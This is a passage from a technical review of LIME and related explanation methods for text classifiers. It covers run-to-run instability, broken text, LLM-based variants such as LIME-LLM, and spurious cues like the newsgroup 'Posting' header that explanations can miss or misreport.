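where *s* is the spread of the classifier's outputs that the surrogate doesn't account for. With *s* = 0.2 and 5,000 copies, the error is 0.006, and the proximity weights make it somewhat larger because some copies count for little. In the explanation of document 83, "Posting" had a weight of −0.157, so it should turn up in every run. "Have" and "There" had weights of −0.011 and −0.010, and in another run other words could easily take their places.

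Long documents make this worse because when hundreds of words each contribute a little, most weights are no larger than the error. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes this problem in pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default 5,000 copies, explanations of the same report changed from one run to the next. Stable explanations needed about 50,000 copies, which would cut the error to about a third according to the formula. The extra copies raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes.

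The package lets users fix the random seed so that every run deletes the same words. This makes an explanation reproducible but not more accurate, because every run repeats the same random errors, and the user can no longer see how large they are. It is more informative to run LIME ten times with different seeds and keep the words that appear in nearly every explanation.

Researchers have proposed many modified versions of LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list more than a dozen along with their drawbacks. Some of those meant to reduce the variation are:

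- S-LIME, which decides during the run how many copies it needs. How well it works can depend on the type of classifier.
- DLIME, which replaces random sampling with a fixed procedure based on clusters in the data. It may miss subtle patterns.
- BayLIME, which combines the copies with prior beliefs about which features matter. Wrong beliefs bias the result, and a user who assumed that header words don't matter could hide the very problem LIME is good at finding.
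- OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width that balances stability against accuracy, at a high computing cost.

Much of this work concerns tables of numbers. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), for example, replaces LIME's random copies with pairs of points just on either side of the classifier's decision boundary. On six tabular datasets and three types of network, its surrogate matched the classifier better than the alternatives did in 16 of 18 cases. However, the method relies on making tiny changes to numerical inputs, and a word such as "Posting" can't be changed by a tiny amount.

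Variation between runs can also distort tests of whether LIME's explanation changes when researchers reword a text slightly. Such a test can attribute a change to the rewording when the explanation would have changed anyway. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that one such test may have underestimated LIME's stability. A fair test would start with several runs of LIME on the unchanged text.

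*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method, identifies four problems: instability, explanations that aren't specific to the document, surrogates that don't match the classifier, and the amount of computation required. Using more copies reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a surrogate that has the wrong shape or copies that provide little information about the original text.

### The problem of broken text

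LIME may shorten "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", and the classifier's output on such a fragment may be a poor guide to how it handles the full sentence. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026), which made 500 masked versions of an artificial clinical note, calls this a fundamental flaw of methods like LIME.

The objection matters less for the newsgroup classifiers, which ignore word order and so are unaffected by broken sentence structure, than for BERT and other networks that process words in context. Even with those networks, LIME usually found a single decisive token in the planted-shortcut tests, although its copies were just as broken. Given 3,000 copies, it ranked that token first in at least 94% of texts with every way of removing words, apart from one result of 93%. Broken text seems to do more harm when the effect depends on several words together.

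The clinical study also found that LIME often highlighted underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and". The study treats these as uninformative and removes them from its second chart. This is risky when looking for spurious words, because a filter that removed formatting artefacts such as "posting" would have made the newsgroup classifier look fine. In a clinical note, "no" may also be the most important word in the sentence. It is better to delete a strange word from the original text and see whether the prediction changes.

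### Filling the gaps with a language model

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try to avoid broken text altogether. Their method chooses a set of words to remove, as LIME does, and then uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps while leaving every other word unchanged. It makes only 20 altered texts per explanation. The language model is told to preserve the classifier's original label in half of them and to change it in the other half. When the label should change, the instructions forbid synonyms of important words, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great".

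The method runs the classifier on the altered texts and fits a linear surrogate to its outputs as usual. It keeps the remaining words fixed, unlike LLiMe, an earlier method that asks a language model for free paraphrases. If a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, the surrogate can't separate their effects on the prediction.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods with BERT as the classifier on 150 short texts: 50 film reviews from SST-2, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. Each text had a human rationale, the words that people had marked as the reason for its label. The scores below are the chance that a word inside the rationale ranks above a word outside it. SHAP, like LIME, is based on removing words, but it uses a way of averaging taken from game theory.

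| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, but with only 50 texts per collection, its lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 could easily be chance. Its scores also depend on the language model, and fell to 0.578, 0.550 and 0.578 when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model refused to paraphrase hate speech, so its score there means little.

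LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, while an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would have given 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's score. Mihaila and colleagues blame broken text, which they say gives no signal on CoLA, but a lack of signal would not explain a score so far below 0.5.

One possible cause is that LIME was explaining the wrong class. The package explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. Class 1 is usually "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, the opposites of the labels in this test, so words that made a post hateful would get negative weights. The SST-2 sample was half positive and half negative, so the errors would roughly cancel out there, and the score was close to 0.5. This is a guess, but it fits all three scores better than the broken-text explanation does.

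The paper also gives standard LIME's default kernel width as 0.75. According to the package's documentation, the default for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The default for text is 25, which is also the value in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around the official text explainer. If Mihaila and colleagues ran the text explainer unchanged, the 0.75 is only an error in the description. If they set the width to 0.75, removing one word from a 20-word sentence would reduce a copy's weight to about 0.003, and removing two would reduce it to almost nothing, so the comparison would be with a badly configured version of LIME.

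### Why agreement with people is the wrong test

These scores measure whether an explanation resembles a human rationale, so even with a perfect baseline they would not show which method is best at finding spurious words. If a classifier relies on spurious words, a faithful explanation will include them, even though no sensible person would mark them.

Scoring explanations against the words people mark can give lower scores to methods that better expose what a classifier uses. For example, people might mark "God" and "atheists" in a newsgroup post while the classifier relies only on "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP". An explanation that ranks those three header words first, gives every religious word a negative weight and gives the rest of the post zero weight would score zero. A program that highlighted religious words without looking at the classifier would score 1.

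Mihaila and colleagues wanted to study the classifier's valid reasoning, so they used only texts it had labelled correctly. This doesn't rule out spurious reasoning, because a classifier can label a text correctly because of header words, as happened with document 83.

LIME-LLM's design may also bias it towards sensible-looking words. It tends to remove words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model then tries to change the label by replacing them. A language model asked to make an atheist's post sound Christian would presumably rewrite the argument and leave the header alone. If the method did remove "Posting", the language model could put it back, as BERT did with "stepping". Twenty altered texts are also too few to separate the effects of 20 or more words from the data alone, so the choice of which words to remove strongly influences the result.

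The paper gives two accounts of who wrote the human rationales for SST-2 and CoLA. Its main text says that two people labelled the test texts independently, but its appendix says that they checked rationales drafted by an earlier version of the language model Claude. If the appendix is right, the test partly measures whether one version of Claude agrees with another.

Agreement with people is a reasonable measure of whether an explanation will make sense to readers. Testing whether LIME-LLM can expose a shortcut would require planting one, as Bastings and colleagues did. Mihaila and colleagues did not run such a test. Filling gaps with fluent text is a sensible idea, but until someone runs that test, the case for replacing LIME with LIME-LLM in a search for spurious words is weak.

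### When the classifier is a large language model

Many people now classify text by giving a large language model a document and a list of labels. LIME still works in principle, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The most obvious difficulty is the cost of running the model on the many altered copies of a document that LIME uses for each explanation.

Suppose a newsgroup post has 300 tokens and the instructions have 50. An average copy keeps about half of the post, so each query has about 200 tokens, and the 5,000 queries for one explanation total a million tokens. Explaining all 717 test posts, as SP-LIME requires, would take more than 700 million tokens. A single explanation of a 3,000-token pathology report, with 50,000 copies, would take about 75 million.

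LIME-LLM needs far fewer queries to the classifier, but it needs a language model to write the altered texts. With Claude, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each, compared with 11 hours for LLiMe. Mihaila and colleagues tested only short texts, so it is unclear how many altered texts a long document would need.

For long inputs, removing larger units than words takes less compute. Interpreto can treat each sentence as one feature. A post with 300 tokens might have 20 sentences, and LIME would need far fewer copies of the post to estimate their weights. The user could then run LIME on the words of the one or two sentences that matter most. This would suit the newsgroup header well, because the posting-host line could be its own unit. It would work less well for a name like "Keith" that is scattered through the post.

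LIME also needs a probability, and some services return only the model's answer. Eshuijs and colleagues could read GPT-2's internal scores for "A" and "B" and ignore every other possible word. Without access to these scores, the user can record the answer as 0 or 1, but then a deletion that weakens the prediction without reversing it doesn't change the recorded value. Asking the same question ten times and counting the answers gives a rough probability, but takes ten times as many queries.

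The classifier in this setting is the language model together with its instructions. Changing "Is this post about atheism or Christianity?" to "Which newsgroup did this post come from?" could make "Posting" a legitimate clue, and a small change in wording or in the order of the labels might shift LIME's weights. LIME should therefore alter only the document, and its explanation applies only to the instructions used. It would be sensible to repeat the analysis with two or three wordings of the instructions before attributing a word's influence to the model alone.

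A capable language model may also use the remaining words to infer much of what LIME deletes. If it can infer "Posting", LIME would give that word too low a weight. Deleting the whole header line avoids this.

There is less reason to expect this shortcut in a model that has only been given instructions, because it hasn't been trained on the collection's labels. It could still pick up the header from a few labelled examples in the prompt, or have memorized the newsgroups in its general training, since the posts have been public for decades. Fine-tuning brings back the original problem. About 75 of nearly 25,000 reviews were enough to teach GPT-2 to judge a film by its actor.

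## Which spurious cues can LIME miss or report wrongly?

The tests of LIME's reliability mostly used planted cues that it could delete, such as a token or an actor's name. Many spurious cues are harder to delete. In the newsgroup data, "Posting" points to atheism and its absence points to Christianity. LIME can only delete words that are in a post, so it can't show that the absence of "Posting" contributed to a prediction of Christianity.

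### Missing words

LIME can miss a spurious word that is absent from the post it is explaining. Suppose a classifier uses only the word "Posting" and takes its probabilities from the training posts. It gives Christianity a probability of 0.01 if a post contains the word and 0.71 if it doesn't. If LIME is run on a devout post without the word, none of the copies it generates will contain "Posting" either, because, as Mardaoui and Garreau note, the copies contain only words that were already in the document. The classifier returns 0.71 for every copy, even a blank one, so LIME gives every word a weight of zero.

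Suppose the classifier also uses "church", which raises the probability from 0.71 to 0.85. LIME gives "church" a weight of 0.14, and the chart shows one sensible word. But only 55.5% of the training posts are Christian, so the missing header line had already raised the probability by about 0.15, slightly more than "church" did. This effect is part of the surrogate's intercept, which the chart doesn't show. An unusually high intercept is a warning sign, but the reader can't tell from it which word is missing, because it combines the effects of "Posting", "Keith" and every other word that the post lacks.

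Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied explanations for labels whose only cause is a missing word. They trained RoBERTa many times on ten-word sentences. One class always contained the name "John", and the other had a random word in its place. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the words and, like LIME, can score only words in the text.

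For the sentences without "John", the explanations were flatter, with slightly more relevance at the start, at the end and around the replaced word. Each network's explanation correlated at about 0.7 with the average of the others, compared with about 0 for random explanations. So explanations can agree fairly well with each other even when none of them can show the real reason.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, suggest explaining the same class on inputs that do contain the cue. For the newsgroups, this means explaining how the words in atheist posts affect the probability of Christianity, as LIME's explanation of document 83 did. If the classifier covered 20 newsgroups, the user would have to request such an explanation, for example by explaining the probability of Christianity for posts about hockey. The simplest way to see how much the missing line matters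 for one Christian post is to insert it.

A repair can also fix only half of such a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant one did. They then penalised explanations of the "benign" output that relied on the patch. Accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%. But when they put patches on the malignant images instead, the networks got only 17% of those right, because they still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

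Also penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output raised this figure to 43%, and accuracy without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on clean data. Ross and colleagues' penalty adds up the log probabilities of all classes, so it is closer to this second version.

### Length, formatting and word order

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that some model behaviour can't be explained by the presence or absence of parts of the input. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no single patch accounts for the label.

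The length of a text is a similar cue. Suppose a classifier's probability of "negative" rises by 0.001 for every word in a review. For a 300-word review in which "the" occurs 15 times, a surrogate that could use every word would fit perfectly, with a weight of 0.015 for "the" and 0.001 for any word that occurs once. By default, however, LIME keeps only the ten words with the largest weights, here the ten most common, and refits the surrogate.

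Copies that keep one word tend to keep others too, so the weights of the ten words also include part of the effect of the words LIME left out. If the ten words account for 80 of the 300 words, "the" gets a weight of about 0.03 and a word that occurs five times gets about 0.02. The chart would show ten common words, all with small weights of the same sign, and a reader could easily dismiss them as noise.

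This may be why *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* found that LIME often highlighted words such as "no" and "and". The classifier used 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient with kidney stones had stayed longer than the median. A long stay plausibly produces a long summary, so these words could be a sign that the classifier used length. The study didn't test this, but it would be easy to check by adding neutral sentences to a summary or cutting some.

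Formatting cues are even harder to detect with LIME. By default, LIME splits text at every character that isn't a letter, a digit or an underscore, as DIANNA's wrapper shows. Punctuation and line breaks therefore never get weights, and they stay in every altered copy. One copy in the clinical study contains the fragment "type diabetes, chronic disease", in which the commas remain after the words between them were removed. If a classifier relied on exclamation marks, their effect would go into the intercept, as with missing words. This matters for BERT, which reads punctuation, but not for a bag-of-words model that ignores it.

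LIME also never changes the order of the words it keeps, so it can miss a cue that depends on word order. For example, one classifier might output 1 only if "NNTP" comes before "Posting", and another might output 1 if both words appear in any order. For a long post with "NNTP" first, LIME would give both words a weight of about 0.63 for either classifier. Swapping the two words would change only the first classifier's output.

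### Overlap and writing style

In natural language inference, a well-known shortcut is to predict "entailment" if the two sentences share many words. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) includes an example with the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

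Suppose a classifier uses only this overlap, and the user joins the two sentences into one text for LIME. When LIME deletes "manager" from both sentences, every remaining word of the hypothesis still occurs in the premise. The overlap stays at 100% in every copy that has any of the hypothesis left, so LIME gives every word a weight close to zero.

If LIME treats each occurrence separately, deleting "manager" from the premise lowers the overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. The chart would then show "manager", "secretary" and "encouraged" in the premise as evidence for entailment, with weights near zero for the same words in the hypothesis. A reader who already suspected overlap might recognise this pattern, but the chart doesn't show the relation between the words.

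*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) sorts shortcuts in text into occurrence, style and concept. One of its style examples is text rewritten in the manner of Shakespeare. LIME might highlight "Hark" in one such text and "thou" in the next. If 50 words each contribute 0.01 to the prediction, the style as a whole contributes 0.5, but no single word stands out.

Style can also indicate where a text came from. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) analysed SUBJ, a collection of sentences labelled subjective or objective. The subjective sentences came from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and the objective ones from plot summaries on IMDb. Phrases such as "this movie" and "the film" appeared in 980 sentences, 86% of them subjective. Phrases such as "his wife" and "his father" appeared in 1,628, of which 80% were objective. LIME could highlight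 "film" in one sentence and "wife" in another, and the reader would have to work out that the classifier was distinguishing reviews from plot summaries.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on length or overlap can test for that directly, but a cue that nobody has thought of is harder to find. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem using images. It did not test LIME, so its results apply to LIME only by analogy.

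They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In the training images, they tied one cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to a single class. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. For the comparison networks, this share had to be below 10% for every cue.

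They tested four methods that produce heatmaps, which highlight the important parts of an image, and used three measures of how similar the heatmaps were:

- The known-cue measure compares the heatmap for an image that contains the cue with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure uses images without the cue and compares the heatmaps of a network that relies on it with those of one that doesn't. A high score means that nothing would alert the user.
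- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue. A high score means that a sound network's heatmaps look like those of a network with the shortcut.

The table gives the range across the four methods for the bone-age networks. By the paper's rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity.

| Measure | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
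|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they didn't highlight the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Their results support this less clearly, because three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 on the cause-for-concern measure for the tag, and by their own definition such weak similarity should be a warning. However, someone inspecting a single network has no sound network to compare it with, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't show what is wrong.

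Their study of 200 people tests the practical question more directly. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw predictions from a dog-breed network with heatmaps, scores for concepts such as floppy ears, the most influential training images, or no explanation. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants rated whether they would recommend the network from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings.

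| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Network with shortcut, not told | Network with shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People clearly rejected the network with the shortcut only if they knew about the possible cues and saw concept scores. Among people who didn't know about the cues, the median rating was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one, so explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The influential images lowered the rating of the sound network just as much, so they didn't help people tell the two networks apart.

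### The reply

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the three measures are hard to interpret. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure in one of their tests, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

Another proposed test has a program look at one explanation and guess whether the network behind it relies on a spurious cue. For each of three cues (a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), the test used 100 networks trained with the cue and 100 trained without it. The program learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks and was tested on the other 60. The score is the program's accuracy, and random guessing would give 0.5. The images came from two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The table shows the range of scores across the three cues.

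| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, no cue and another class | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, no cue and another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

On 3dshapes, the program could identify the faulty networks almost perfectly from heatmaps, even when the images lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person do the same. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about spurious cues, often in a form that people can't see.

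This doesn't contradict the study of 200 people, because a program may find a pattern that people miss. The program also learned from 70 networks that relied on the cue in question. A developer wouldn't have such a collection, and building one for the newsgroups would require already knowing about "Posting". The reply shows that better tools may be possible, but a developer who has one classifier and no particular cue in mind couldn't use it to check that classifier.

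The spurious cue is much easier to spot in the newsgroup example than in either experiment. The scikit-learn developers had documented the header words, but even a reader who doesn't know this can see "Posting" in LIME's chart and recognize that it has nothing to do with religion. The crowd workers in the 2016 experiment had no list of words to look for either. "Posting" is therefore like the hospital tag in an image that contains it, though a reader who looked only at Christian posts would almost never see the word. A cue such as length or writing style is more like the blur.

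*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. The proof covers methods that are both linear, meaning that the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations, and complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. LIME's weights don't have to add up to that difference, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to LIME. The paper's practical advice does apply, and the insertion test for "Posting" follows it by deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test that.

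### False alarms

A word can look spurious and still carry real information. Friedman and colleagues found that negative film reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention the film's length. Phrases such as "90 minutes" occurred in 1,412 training reviews, 77% of them negative. If LIME listed "minutes", a developer might delete it as arbitrary, even though a reviewer who complains about losing 90 minutes is expressing an opinion.

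Ratings such as "4/10" are another example. LIME splits them at the slash, and "10" alone looks meaningless because it also occurs in "10/10". But reviewers use the full rating to state their opinion exactly, so it is spurious only if the classifier is supposed to judge reviews by their prose.

LIME can also highlight words that hardly affect the prediction. In the clinical study, removing the top one or two words from a summary usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, but removing more than three or four made little further difference. Several words in a ten-word list therefore had little effect on the prediction.

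The most misleading false alarms may be words that resemble the real cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment on beer reviews where some articles, such as "the", correlated with the label and others didn't. It argues that highlighting an article the classifier ignores is worse than highlighting an unrelated word, because readers will assume that the article matters too. Similarly, a newsgroup explanation that lists "Lines" next to "Posting" suggests that the classifier uses the whole header, when it may not.

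Broken text can also cause false alarms. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how it can systematically distort a model's predictions. For example, the newsgroup forest may tend to predict Christianity when few words are left in a post, since most training posts without "Posting" are Christian. Ordinary words in an atheist post would then get small weights in favour of atheism only because they make the copy longer. This might be why "have" and "There" appeared in the explanation of document 83.

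### False comfort

The opposite mistake is to trust a classifier because the words LIME highlights look sensible. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) explains that methods such as LIME show which phrase influenced a model but not what the phrase represents to the model. Readers fill that gap with their own assumptions, which may be wrong.

For example, if the atheism newsgroup contained a long argument about whether animals can act morally, a classifier could learn to associate "morality" with atheism. The word looks like a good reason for the label, but it may only identify one discussion from 1993. The classifier could then mislabel a Christian essay on morality.

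Friedman and colleagues found such topics in QQP, a dataset of Quora question pairs labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Questions about New Year's resolutions, World War 3 and the 2016 presidential election were surprisingly common, and these topics were strong evidence that a pair had the same meaning. If LIME highlighted "resolutions" in both questions, a reader would probably assume that the classifier had compared the questions. It could instead have learned that pairs on this topic usually match.

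Names can also mislead. In the film reviews, names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll occurred in 174 training reviews, 95.5% of them negative. A film fan might find it reasonable for a classifier to use these names, but the classifier could then mislabel a favourable review of a Seagal film.

Hase and Bansal's experiment showed that a high rating from readers doesn't guarantee that an explanation is reliable either. Filtering the list of words can also make it more reassuring without changing the classifier. In the clinical study, the top words after filtering include "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", which the study calls more plausible signs of clinical reasoning, but the classifier was the same as before. A developer can also deliberately build a model that hides a shortcut from such checks.

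### Training examples and word statistics

Instead of highlighting words, one can look for the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the model had trained without a particular example. Han and colleagues score training example *i* as

∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the model's weights that would raise the loss fastest. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A high positive score means the example supports the prediction.

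For the sentences about the manager and the secretary, the most influential training pairs had little to do with either person, but the premise and hypothesis shared many words in every pair. These pairs make the overlap much easier to notice than a list of highlighted words does. As a basic check of the scores, Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained BERT. Its average confidence on the inference task fell by 11.6 percentage points, compared with a change of 0.1 points when they removed a random 10%.

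Scoring 10,000 training examples by their influence on one prediction took about ten minutes on a graphics card. Someone still has to notice what the top examples have in common, which is hard when, for example, ten Christian posts all lack the same header line. Han and colleagues also warn that a pattern in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

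Statistics over the whole collection handle missing words better. Friedman and colleagues first fit a grammar to the texts without using the labels. They then look for words and phrases with high mutual information with the labels, which is

*I* = Σ *p*(*y*, *z*) log₂ [*p*(*y*, *z*) / (*p*(*y*) × *p*(*z*))]

where *y* is the label, *z* is 1 if the text contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Since it includes the texts without the pattern, absence counts as well as presence. For "Posting" in the newsgroup training posts, the result is about 0.29 bits. The uncertainty about a post's newsgroup is 0.99 bits, so knowing whether the word is there removes 29% of it.

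The grammar also groups related phrases. In the film reviews, it put "4/10", letter grades and star ratings into one category, whereas LIME would show separate fragments in separate reviews. It can also match words across a pair of sentences to find patterns such as replacing "man" with "woman", which usually goes with the label "contradiction". UNMASK can also find overlap and similar relations if someone can write them as code.

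Like the odds ratio, these statistics describe only the data, but a developer could use them to choose suspect words for deletion and insertion tests, including words that many posts lack.
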